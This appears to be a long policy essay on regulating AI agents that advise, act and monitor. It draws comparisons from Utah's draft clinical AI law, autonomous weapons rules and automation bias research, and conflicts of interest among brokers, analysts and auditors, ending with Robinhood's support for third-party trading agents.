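Utah published its own draft law on 24 November, summarised in Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). The draft sorts clinical AI by what happens before a clinician decides. An assistive system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider makes an affirmative decision. A directive system acts before any clinician review but must follow a protocol approved in advance. An integrated autonomous system diagnoses, treats or prescribes with no "meaningful review". Directive and autonomous systems could operate only under a temporary agreement like Doctronic's.

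Under the draft, review is meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluates the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches her, and has the authority to change or reject it. The draft rules out checking a sample, checking afterwards, confirming only that the system ran, and letting the output go ahead unless the clinician stops it. It also rules out review by someone who has too many outputs to check, too little time or too little information. Doctronic's second and third phases would fail this test.

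Utah's line between roles is easier to apply than the FDA's. An investigator can usually tell from a log whether a clinician decided before the order went out, whereas the FDA's test, "able to review the basis", depends on the quality of an explanation. Under Utah's draft, the investigator must still judge when a clinician has too little time, but only after establishing who acted first.

The draft also adds an entity rule, under which whoever controls a system that acts before review would count as a health care provider for malpractice purposes. Those in control include the developer and anyone with the practical ability to configure or disable the system, and a patient could recover full damages from any of them. A hospital might therefore be liable along with its supplier.

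### A hospital agent and an antibiotic

In this invented case, a hospital agent looks after a man admitted with pneumonia. At 14:00 it suggests a penicillin. At 14:05 it sends the order to the pharmacy. From 14:40, when the first dose begins, it watches him for an allergic reaction.

The FDA's four criteria apply to the suggestion. The agent can meet them if it works from written notes and laboratory results, gives its advice to the doctor and shows her the guideline it followed. If the agent read the chest X-ray itself, the function would be a device. Offering only penicillin might also make it a device, because the new enforcement policy covers a single recommendation only when there is one appropriate option, and pneumonia often has several suitable treatments. The line between device and non-device functions is least reliable if the man is deteriorating fast, because the doctor then has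 no time to review the agent's reasons, however clearly it presents them.

Liability may also make the advice harder for a doctor to refuse. In a Brown University study that Nonalgorithmic describes, 652 adults read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. When the case involved no AI, 56.3% sided with the patient. When an AI had flagged the bleed, 72.9% did, but this fell to 48.8% among those told that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. The participants were judging a hypothetical case, and real juries may differ, but a doctor who expects juries to react this way has a reason to follow the agent against her own judgement.

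The rule for the order at 14:05 depends on who made the decision. If the doctor approved the penicillin, her licence covers the order and the agent only transmitted it. If she did not, the agent prescribed it, and nobody can be held to the standard of a prescriber under state licensing law. The FDA's exemption for advice wouldn't apply in that case, because the software is no longer supporting a professional's decision. Utah's pilot wouldn't cover the order, because it excludes new prescriptions and short courses of antibiotics. Under Utah's draft law, the order would need a temporary agreement and, for a directive system, an approved protocol.

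The difficult case is an order that goes through automatically after five minutes unless the doctor objects. It may look like her decision in the hospital's records, but Utah's draft would treat it as the agent's.

The first criterion also applies to watching for a reaction. If the agent analyses signals from the bedside monitor, that function is a device. The least intrusive of the three tasks then gets the closest federal scrutiny, because what the FDA counts as a device depends partly on the type of data. If the agent reads only the nurses' notes, the same task may not be reviewed, even though the agent would probably notice a reaction later than it would from the monitor's signals.

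"Monitoring" also has two meanings here, as it does in finance. Watching a patient is part of treatment, and doctors do it for their own prescriptions. But a reaction to penicillin is also evidence that the agent's advice was wrong, so an agent that watches the patient is checking its own work. Neither the FDA's criteria nor the licence requires an independent check.

Suppose the man has a penicillin allergy, recorded only in a letter from another hospital that the agent never received. The agent suggests penicillin, orders it and then, finding no allergy on file, attributes his rash to a fever. The FDA's multiple-function policy could expose this weakness if one developer submitted the monitoring function for review and had to explain how it relied on the same record as the other functions. If the hospital had connected products from two suppliers, the combination might not be described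 in either supplier's application. The doctor's licence covers the whole episode, and a licensing board could ask why she didn't check for allergies. But the board could not question the agent, and disciplining the doctor would not correct the agent's record for the next patient.

A separate pharmacist might have prevented the harm by asking the man about allergies before releasing the drug.

### Separating prescribing from dispensing

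In Taiwan and South Korea, doctors traditionally profited from selling the drugs they prescribed. Both governments decided to separate prescribing from selling, which gives some evidence of what happens when a law takes away one of a professional's two roles.

Taiwan began separating prescribing from dispensing in 1997, starting in its largest cities, but a clinic could keep dispensing if it employed a pharmacist on site. *Impact of separating drug prescribing and dispensing on provider behaviour* (Chou, Yip and colleagues, 2003) compared visits before and after the change, using clinics in areas without the reform as a control group. At clinics without an on-site pharmacist, the probability of a prescription and the drug spending per visit both fell by 12% to 36% relative to the control group. The reform had no significant effect at clinics with an on-site pharmacist, or on total health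 spending. Clinics chose whether to hire a pharmacist, so those that did may have differed in other ways. Still, the result suggests that a second professional changes little when the prescriber's own business employs her and keeps the profit.

South Korea prohibited most dispensing by doctors in July 2000. In *Antibiotic use following a Korean national policy to prohibit medication dispensing by physicians*, Park, Soumerai and colleagues (2005) compared insurance claims from before and after the ban. Antibiotic prescribing for viral illness, which antibiotics do not help, fell from 80.8% of cases to 72.8%. For bacterial illness, which they often do help, it fell only from 91.6% to 89.7%.

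The ban was national, so the study had no unaffected region for comparison, and doctors' strikes and higher medical fees came in the same period. But a general decline in prescribing would probably have affected both kinds of illness about equally. The larger drop for viral illness suggests that the ban mainly removed prescriptions patients didn't need. Nearly three in four viral cases still ended with an antibiotic, so most of the unneeded prescriptions remained. Doctors may have prescribed from habit or because patients expected it, and separating the roles doesn't change either.

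If the hospital used a second instance to check the first one's orders, that instance could easily resemble the on-site pharmacist. It would have a different name in the log, but the same company would configure it and profit from the orders it let through. A pharmacist who works for someone else and can question the patient directly is closer to the arrangement that made a difference in Taiwan.

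## Does advice stay advice once a human must approve it? The record in military law

For armies, as in Utah's draft law on clinical AI, it matters greatly whether a person decides before a system acts. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, limits whom and what armies may attack. Much of the debate about AI in war is about whether a person or a machine chose the target.

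In an invented example, an army brigade uses an AI agent to look for rocket launchers. At 06:10 the agent identifies a truck in drone video as a launcher and recommends a strike. At 06:11 a captain approves. At 06:12 the agent sends an armed drone, and at 06:20 it reports that the drone destroyed a launcher. Within ten minutes, the agent has advised, acted and monitored. If the captain's approval counts as choosing the target, the strictest rules on autonomous weapons do not apply to the agent.

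### The line in US policy

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. Its January 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

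A semi-autonomous weapon can find and identify potential targets, bring them to the operator's attention, rank the ones she selects, time the shot and steer itself to the target, but the operator must keep control over the decision to select. Because the captain approved one truck, the brigade's agent is semi-autonomous on that strike. If she had told it to destroy any launcher it found in the valley, it would have been selecting targets itself.

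The classification determines whether a weapon needs a special review by senior defence officials.

| Type of weapon | Example | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | A missile that homes in on a target its operator chose | No |
| Autonomous but supervised, for defending a base or vessel against sudden or massed attack | A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles unless the crew stops it | No |
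| Most other autonomous weapons | A drone that searches an area and picks its own targets | Before formal development and again before use in the field |

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the review, but they still need testing and a legal review, and their design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

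Software that only advises is harder to classify under the directive. If the agent sent approved targets straight to a drone, it would be part of a semi-autonomous weapon. If it only compiled a list, and staff officers passed their choices to an artillery unit, it would probably not be a weapon system, although the department's general AI policies would apply. It would avoid the senior review in both cases, so US policy does treat advice more lightly. The directive calls for displays that trained operators can readily understand, but it sets no minimum time for a decision and doesn't specify what evidence an operator must examine.

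The 2023 revision changed little here. It added a flowchart and a working group to help officials through the review, but Breaking Defense, a trade publication, found no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks.

A larger change may be coming. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS wants the new policy to treat the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That could bring much advisory software under the directive. A more cautious proposal in Just Security, a law and policy journal, would keep the directive's structure but tighten its definitions, since people routinely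 confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". A Senate panel has also approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

### The Geneva definition

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) reported that international forums still used no agreed definition of these weapons. On 4 September the convention's group of governmental experts adopted by consensus a report containing a working definition. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a legal analysis of that text, is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?"

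An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), centers its definition on a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A system still meets the definition if a person sets the target's parameters in advance.

The experts argued until the last day about which systems the definition should cover. In an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair explains that the final definition depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or primary function. The group had considered proposals based on purpose but did not adopt them. The EU AI Act takes the opposite approach and starts from the provider's intended purpose.

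The difference matters for any system whose approval step can be switched off. Suppose the brigade's agent has a setting that lets it strike without the captain's approval. On the chair's reading, the agent seems to be an autonomous weapon even on days when she approves every strike, because it can work without her. The US definitions leave more room for argument, because the brigade may say that although the agent can select targets, it is intended to strike only those she picks.

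The chair also explained that people select a group of targets only if they have determined the group themselves, such as a particular formation of vehicles. If they name only a category and the system decides which objects belong to it, the system selects the targets. So the captain selects the targets when she approves "the four trucks by the bridge", but the system selects them when she approves "launchers".

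This is a working definition, and some governments read it narrowly. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the report created no new legal obligations and that its references to human control did not require constant direct control of a weapon.

Software that only recommends targets falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), the law professor Aurel Sari explains that the capacity to select a target separates autonomous weapons from decision-support tools, which inform a human's choice. But Sari thinks the experts spent too little time on what selection involves. It is a process with many stages that people and machines usually share.

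### What governments decided in November

The convention's parties met in November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' report. They gave the group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to write an international instrument on autonomous weapons, and put off deciding whether it would be binding. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States favoured voluntary norms and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The convention works by consensus, so their opposition was enough to block a mandate for a binding treaty.

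Many governments wanted to go further. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 76 states ready to negotiate from the experts' text, including a majority of the convention's parties. Austria was among them, although it complained at a preparatory meeting that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) had similar reservations but considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations.

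Even if the new instrument becomes binding, it may do little about advisory software, because the mandate concerns autonomous weapons. The December 2025 draft would have states act against "automation bias", the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's recommendations, but only for autonomous weapons. This bias is at least as much a problem for people who approve recommendations as for people who supervise autonomous weapons.

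### Must lawyers review software that advises?

An older rule, Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, might apply more broadly. When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare", the state must determine whether international law would prohibit using it in some or all circumstances. Each state carries out its own reviews and need not publish them.

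The duty doesn't bind every state. The United States never ratified the protocol and reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Türkiye is not a party either, and stated for the record in September that each state would conduct reviews according to its own obligations. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) wants the Geneva text on reviews and testing to become the basis for legal rules.

Lawyers disagree about whether Article 36 covers decision support. Those who think it does argue that "means or method of warfare" must be wider than "weapon", or the drafters would not have added it. The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska argues for reviewing AI decision-support systems because they can affect how armed forces make decisions that the law governs. A program that systematically mistakes farm vehicles for launchers can cause unlawful attacks even if it never controls a weapon.

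The opposing view is that a recommendation does not injure anyone unless a person acts on it, and the law already binds that person. If everything that influenced a targeting decision were a means of warfare, states would have to review maps and radios too. Reviewing a program might also achieve little, because it could be safe with a careful staff and dangerous with a hurried one.

The point about maps is fair, but a regulator could answer it by covering only software that proposes particular people or objects for attack, which a map does not do. A review also need not assume that staff will be careful, because it could attach conditions, such as requiring them to see the original video. The narrower reading also has an odd result. Lawyers must review the brigade's agent when it is linked to an armed drone, because the link makes it part of a weapon. If the captain instead copied the coordinates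 into a message to an artillery unit, the need for a review would be in dispute, even though the agent would make the same mistakes.

### Status and conduct

The law of armed conflict has long combined entity-based and function-based rules. Soldiers are lawful targets because of their status, even when asleep in barracks. Civilian status protects people from attack, but they lose that protection "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Soldiers can also gain protection through their conduct, by surrendering.

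Hospitals follow the same pattern. A hospital is protected because of what it is, but it can lose that protection if someone uses it, outside its humanitarian work, for acts harmful to the enemy, such as storing ammunition for troops in the field. Treating wounded soldiers does not count as such an act. Even when protection can be lost, the attacker must take the extra step of giving a warning first, with a reasonable time to comply where appropriate.

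A regulator could use this structure for AI agents. A system registered as an advisor would get lighter rules by default and lose them once it began to act, perhaps after a warning to the deployer. The regulator would not have to classify every step in advance, but someone would still have to notice when the system began to act.

The law of war sometimes treats a human advisor's advice as part of the action. In 2009 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes compliance with this law, published guidance on when civilians are taking a direct part in hostilities. A civilian who identifies targets or passes tactical intelligence to an attacking force can count as a direct participant, even if she never touches a weapon. The test is how closely her contribution is tied to a particular attack, so general support for the war effort doesn't count. By that standard, a recommendation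 to strike a particular truck is much closer to execution than a report on where the enemy usually keeps launchers. The guidance is about people who may become targets, so it doesn't settle how to regulate software, but it undermines the assumption that a recommendation must be remote from the harm.

Rules based on conduct are also harder for a machine to apply. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then returns to ordinary service before the strike. The bus is a target only while it serves a military use, whereas a tank is always a military object. The ICRC therefore wants to restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature. It also wants to ban those that target people, because it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which they would not risk attacking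 civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

### Who answers for the strike

Some duties stay the same whether software advises or acts. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, and may owe compensation if they break the law. Under command responsibility, a commander can be guilty of war crimes committed by forces under her effective control. The International Criminal Court requires that she knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. State responsibility and command responsibility are both entity rules, because they depend on a party's position and not on who or what picked the target.

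The same position appears in the Geneva texts. Under the December draft, responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines", and states must have ways of investigating incidents.

These rules are better at holding states responsible than at holding individuals responsible. Suppose the truck was a baker's van, and the captain honestly believed the agent. War crimes generally require more than an honest mistake, so she may not have committed one. If she didn't, her commander has no crime of hers to answer for, and the agent cannot commit a war crime itself. The state may still have broken the law, but the baker's family could struggle to find a court to hear the claim.

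Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, rather than the entity rules, establishes how much checking the captain should have done. It requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful. Sari's Lieber Institute article breaks this duty into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the object's legal status, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the same one. An attacker may know that launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether this vehicle is a launcher or, in Sari's example, an ice-cream van.

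The best argument for lighter rules on advice is that a person who selects the target can finish all of the four tasks before anything fires. If the weapon selects its own target, nobody can finish them before activating it, because there is no particular target yet.

The brigade's agent gathered the video, rated its own confidence and classified the truck, and the captain had a minute to agree. She formally selected the target, but the agent did most of the verification. Sari does not think this alone makes a strike unlawful. He accepts that a machine may perform some of these tasks if the operator can anticipate how it will do so and account for the result afterwards. On that view, even an agent that only advises needs to be predictable and explainable, so there is less reason to regulate it lightly.

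### How people respond to automated advice

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) tested reliance on AI with a representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft in a national security scenario, some with help from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew the least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most.

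This result is a concern for armies because a short course could move soldiers from distrust to overconfidence. But the participants came from the general public, and the study compared people who already differed in knowledge rather than training them and measuring the change.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Across two experiments, more than 500 participants saw brief images, judged whether each showed an enemy or a civilian, and decided whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their judgement in about 58% of cases in one experiment and 67% in the other. Their accuracy fell from roughly 70% to about 50%, no better than guessing.

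The robot's advice was worthless by design, so these figures probably overstate the harm a good system would do. If an agent is right 90% of the time and the captain alone is right 70% of the time, she will make fewer mistakes by always following the agent. But then requiring her approval serves no purpose, because she catches none of the agent's errors.

An older experiment found that people also miss events that an automated aid fails to flag. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flight task. Half had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, these students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no aid and watched the gauges themselves. The students were not trained pilots, but the gap is large. An officer who waits for an agent's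 recommendations could similarly overlook a school that the agent left out.

### When approval was brief

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an enemy missile. According to the British inquiry, the Patriot's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had concentrated on recognising general threats rather than spotting false alarms. A US Defense Science Board task force later reported that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army trained its operators to trust the software. A person decided to fire, but had little time and little reason to doubt the display.

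The facts are much less settled in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* published interviews with six intelligence officers about a system called Lavender, which they said had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The magazine reported that officers knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases, and that they often checked only that the target was a man. One officer said he spent around 20 seconds on each target.

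The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without the military's records. If the officers are right, a human approved each name but verified hardly any. The military's account would make Lavender closer to a reference tool than an advisor.

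Human judgement can also fail when the machine is right. In July 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner about seven minutes after take-off, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system recorded the plane climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacker might. More human control would not have helped unless somebody had checked the recorded altitude.

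### Making approval real

Defenders of human approval can reply that these are failures of preparation that armies can correct, and there is some support for this. A 2024 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Kahn co-wrote, compared how the US Army ran the Patriot with how the Navy ran Aegis, a system that does similar work. The Army's practice leaned towards automatic operation, while the Navy put more emphasis on human control and on understanding the system. The report concluded that an organisation's training and procedures affect automation bias, as does the technology. But the two services have different missions, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of training, and the *Vincennes* itself carried Aegis.

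Better information should help too. The captain could record her own view of the truck before seeing the agent's, which would at least show how often she changes her mind. She could also watch the full video and not just the frames the agent chose, because training alone will not help her if the agent leaves out the moment when the driver unloaded bread.

Giving the approver enough time is the most demanding remedy. If a proper check takes 15 minutes and the agent makes 200 recommendations a day, the brigade needs 50 hours of checking a day, or seven officers working eight-hour shifts. One officer would have less than two and a half minutes for each recommendation. Armies buy these systems largely for speed, so a commander will be tempted to accept the shorter check. Sari makes a related point about autonomous weapons. He considers it "operationally self-defeating" to hand control back to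 a person before each engagement.

A rule that regulated advice more lightly could therefore limit how many recommendations each officer may approve in a shift, and require that she see the evidence and be able to refuse or wait without penalty. The captain could then stop the strike on the baker's van. With only one minute and a cropped image, she probably could not, and regulators would have good reason to treat the agent as having chosen the target.

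## Does holding several roles distort judgement? The record in finance

The captain who approved the strike was short of time, but she had nothing to gain from mistaking a baker's van for a rocket launcher. People who hold two roles in finance often do gain from a wrong answer, because a generous judgement in one role can bring in business for the other. Supporters of separating the roles expect this incentive to bias judgement. Finance is a good place to test that, because share prices and corrected accounts often show later whether a judgement was sound.

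### Brokers who also advise

A US broker carries out trades and may also advise customers within limits. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers anyone in the business of advising others about securities for pay. It excludes a broker whose advice is "solely incidental" to its brokerage business and earns it no "special compensation".

In 2019 the SEC explained that a broker's advice is solely incidental if it is connected with, and reasonably related to, the broker's main business of carrying out trades. The advice may be frequent and matter a great deal to the customer. But unlimited discretion to trade without asking the customer falls outside the exclusion. A broker may agree to review an account from time to time and recommend trades, but the SEC gave continuous monitoring as an example of a service that also falls outside it.

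The ban on special compensation restricts how brokers charge. A 2005 SEC rule let them charge a yearly percentage of a customer's assets without counting as investment advisers. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in 2007, in *Financial Planning Association v. SEC*, because Congress had already decided which brokers to exclude from that category and the SEC could not add more.

A broker that stays within the exclusion has a different standard of conduct from an investment adviser.

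| | Investment adviser | Broker |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Fiduciary duty of care and loyalty | Regulation Best Interest, in force since June 2020 |
| When it applies | Throughout the relationship | When the broker makes a recommendation to an ordinary customer |
| Watching the account | Expected if the firm earns a continuing fee | Only if the broker agrees to do it |
| Conflicts of interest | Eliminate them, or disclose them fully enough for informed consent | Disclose them, reduce some, and end sales contests for particular securities |

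If a firm is registered as both a broker and an investment adviser, the standard depends on which role it is acting in. The type of account, the firm's description of its service and the way it charges all help to establish the role. The saver's agent checks her account every day without being asked, which looks like continuous monitoring, so her firm is probably acting as an investment adviser. A firm registered only as a broker would have trouble offering the same agent.

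The legal standard brokers are held to seems to affect what customers buy. In *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* (2022), Mark Egan, Shan Ge and Johnny Tang studied variable annuities, a retirement product. Insurers typically paid brokers higher commissions for selling the worse annuities, and sales were about five times as sensitive to brokers' interests as to investors'. After the US Labor Department proposed holding brokers to a fiduciary standard on retirement accounts, sales of high-expense annuities fell by 52%, partly because insurers began to offer more low-cost ones. A court threw out the rule in 2018. The proposal applied nationally, so other changes in the market may explain some of the fall, but the fall is evidence that a stricter duty can reduce bias even when the same person still advises and sells.

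Disclosure, which both standards rely on, has a worse record. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen the jar up close. Advisers who were paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when the estimate was too high suggested about $20, and when they had to disclose this incentive they suggested about $24. The people they advised discounted the advice, but not by enough. Guessing the value of coins is very different from choosing a pension, and real advisers have reputations to protect. Still, telling the saver that the firm earns a fee on the bond fund may not help her much if she can't tell how far the fee influenced the recommendation.

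### Analysts whose banks sold the shares

Stock analysts advise investors on which shares to buy. Many work for investment banks, which also earn fees by selling companies' new shares to the public. A bank that has just sold a company's shares has a reason to want its analyst to recommend them.

Roni Michaely and Kent Womack tested this in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (1999). For US companies that first sold shares to the public in 1990 and 1991, they compared "buy" recommendations from the banks that had managed the sales with those from other firms. In the first month that the banks' analysts were free to publish, they issued 50% more buy recommendations than the other firms' analysts. Investors were somewhat wary, since prices rose by 2.7% around a recommendation from the company's own bank and by 4.4% around one from another firm. But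 they were not wary enough, because over the next year the shares that the banks recommended did about 5% worse than shares of similar-sized companies, while those that other firms recommended did about 13% better.

Most banks did better when they recommended companies that another bank had taken public, so their analysts were not simply worse at their jobs. An innocent explanation is harder to rule out. A company choosing a bank may prefer the one whose analyst already thinks most highly of it, so the analyst could be sincere and still too optimistic. An investor loses the same amount either way, but the remedy differs. Cutting the link between an analyst's pay and the bank's deals would address dishonesty, but it would do less to stop companies from choosing banks whose analysts already favour them.

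Brad Barber, Reuven Lehavy and Brett Trueman (2007) compared share recommendations from investment banks and independent research firms from 1996 to mid-2003. The independent firms' "buy" recommendations earned about eight percentage points more a year than the banks', but the banks' "hold" and "sell" recommendations did better than the independents'. This suggests that the banks' analysts could spot bad shares but were slow to downgrade them, particularly after the market peaked in 2000.

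The bias may not have won the banks much business. Alexander Ljungqvist, Felicia Marston and William Wilhelm (2006) examined more than 16,000 US share and bond sales and found no evidence that aggressive recommendations made a bank more likely to get the work. A bank's existing relationship with the company mattered more. In the same study, analysts' incentives did affect their ratings, so a conflict of interest can distort advice without benefiting the firm that allows it.

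Small investors were the most exposed to conflicted advice. In *Are Small Investors Naive about Incentives?* (2007), Ulrike Malmendier and Devin Shanthikumar used trade size to distinguish large investors from small ones. They found that large investors discounted recommendations from analysts whose banks had a stake in the company, while small investors tended to follow them literally.

### What changed after 2003

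In April 2003, ten large investment banks agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle charges by US regulators over biased research. The banks could keep both their research and investment banking businesses but had to separate them internally. Analysts could no longer help to pitch for deals, and bankers could no longer influence analysts' pay or decide which companies they covered. Each bank also had to pay for independent research and offer it to its customers for five years. The settlement resembles the "segregation" option from the debate over big technology companies, because it left both businesses under one owner but separated their staff, budgets and communications.

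Ratings had already become less generous by then. At the peak in mid-2000, about 74% of US recommendations were buys and 2% were sells. By June 2003, buys had fallen to 42% and sells had risen to 17%. A 2002 rule requiring firms to publish the share of their ratings in each category probably contributed, as did a long fall in share prices.

Ohad Kadan, Leonardo Madureira, Rong Wang and Tzachi Zach (2009) studied the effects of the settlement and related rules. They found that after the changes, an analyst whose bank had business with a company was no more likely than other analysts to rate it optimistically. This is good evidence for separating the roles, because a market crash alone wouldn't obviously remove the difference between the two groups. But analysts whose banks had such business were still reluctant to issue pessimistic ratings. Share prices also reacted less to recommendations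 overall, which suggests that the ratings carried less information.

Separation could have caused the loss of information, since analysts who can't talk freely to bankers may learn less about the companies they cover. A change in rating scales could also explain it, because many firms replaced five-step scales with three-step scales at about the same time, and a coarser scale conveys less information.

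### Auditors who sold other services

An auditor monitors a company by checking its accounts on behalf of investors. By the late 1990s the large accounting firms also earned a great deal from consulting for the companies they audited. In 2000 Arthur Andersen received $25 million from the energy company Enron for its audit and $27 million for other work. Enron, which had published misleading accounts for years, collapsed in 2001.

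The wider evidence on whether consulting fees corrupt audits is mixed, although that case persuaded many people that they do. Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson (2002) studied the auditor fees that US companies had to start disclosing in 2001. Companies that paid their auditors relatively more for non-audit services were more likely to just meet or beat profit forecasts, and they made larger discretionary adjustments to their accounts. Both are possible signs that an auditor is letting managers adjust profits.

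Hollis Ashbaugh, Ryan LaFond and Brian Mayhew (2003) then showed that the result depended on the method. When they adjusted for companies' financial performance and measured the fees differently, most of the link disappeared. Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K.R. Subramanyam (2002) tested more directly whether auditors with large consulting fees were less willing to warn that a company might fail. They found no significant link among 1,158 companies in financial distress.

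William Kinney, Zoe-Vonna Palmrose and Susan Scholz (2004) studied companies that later had to correct their accounts. They found no consistent link between corrections and the fees companies paid their auditors for designing financial systems or for internal audit work, two of the services that worried Congress most. Companies that bought tax services from their auditors had fewer corrections, perhaps because the tax work taught the auditors something useful. Fees for miscellaneous other services were associated with more corrections.

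One reason for the disagreement is that a company normally has only one auditor at a time. Michaely and Womack could compare a bank's analyst with an outsider who rated similar shares, and sometimes the same ones, but nobody can observe what an auditor without consulting fees would have concluded about Enron. Companies with complicated or troubled accounts may also choose to buy more consulting. Auditors have reasons to stay honest too, since a failed audit can bring lawsuits and even destroy the firm, as happened to Arthur Andersen.

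Without waiting for the studies, Congress used Section 201 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 to ban accounting firms from providing certain services to public companies while auditing them. The banned services include bookkeeping, designing financial information systems, valuations, internal audit work, management functions, and acting as the company's broker or investment adviser. Tax services remain legal if the company's audit committee approves them in advance. Firms may still sell all of these services to companies they don't audit, so the ban is the "dynamic" separation that Nash and Poland described.

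Later work gives the ban some support. Monika Causholli, Dennis Chambers and Jeff Payne (2014) studied consulting that an auditor might hope to sell in future, since the prospect of new fees could influence an audit more than fees already earned. Before the Act, audits were weaker where clients went on to buy more services from the auditor, but this pattern disappeared afterwards. The Act also created a new audit regulator and made executives certify their accounts, so the change can't be attributed to the ban alone.

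The auditor studies don't justify forbidding every combination of roles. The easiest ban to defend is the one on auditors keeping their clients' books, because they would then be checking their own entries. The saver's agent checks its own work in much the same way when it reports at 21:00 on orders it placed. A brokerage could run the comparison that was impossible for auditors. It could have a second monitor, uninvolved in the trading, review the same accounts for a month and count how often the two monitors disagree.

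An AI agent earns no bonus, so these studies apply mainly to the companies that build and deploy it. A brokerage can instruct its agent to prefer the brokerage's own funds, and a developer could accept payment to have its model mention certain products. Splitting the agent's roles among separate systems would not remove either incentive if the same company configured them all. The 2003 settlement had to restrict analysts' pay and research budgets as well as their conversations with bankers.

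### Robinhood lets in customers' own agents

On 27 May 2026 Robinhood, a US online broker, began letting customers connect AI agents from other companies to its trading platform (Robinhood, 2026). Customers open a separate account, and the agent can trade only with the money they put there. They get a notification of each trade, can follow the agent's activity as it happens, and can disconnect it with one tap. The service began with shares only, but Robinhood plans to add options, cryptocurrency and futures. It says agents will show customers a preview of orders "when appropriate". A related credit card for agents lets customers require their approval for every purchase, but the announcement doesn't mention a similar setting for trades.

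The separate account is a sensible precaution because it caps the loss without anyone having to judge the agent's decisions. If the saver put $2,000 into it, a faulty agent couldn't trade with the other $48,000. But the account doesn't separate the roles. One of Robinhood's own examples, like the saver's agent, looks for imbalances in a portfolio and then rebalances it. Another buys shares in a chosen industry and watches for analysts' upgrades. Unless someone tells that agent to consider which bank employs the analyst, it could follow conflicted ratings as literally as small investors did.

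Robinhood's disclaimers leave most of the responsibility with the customer. The company says it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents and isn't responsible for losses from their decisions. Customers must review the account and make sure the agent is working as intended. The disclaimers also warn that the agents may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time. So the agent advises and executes, and the customer has to monitor it, even though they may be at work when a notification arrives.

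If Robinhood recommends nothing, Regulation Best Interest probably doesn't apply to the agent's choices. Other duties remain, including the duty to seek a favourable price for each order. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 voids any contract term that waives compliance with its rules, so a disclaimer can't remove those duties. A disclaimer can still help show that a particular duty never arose.

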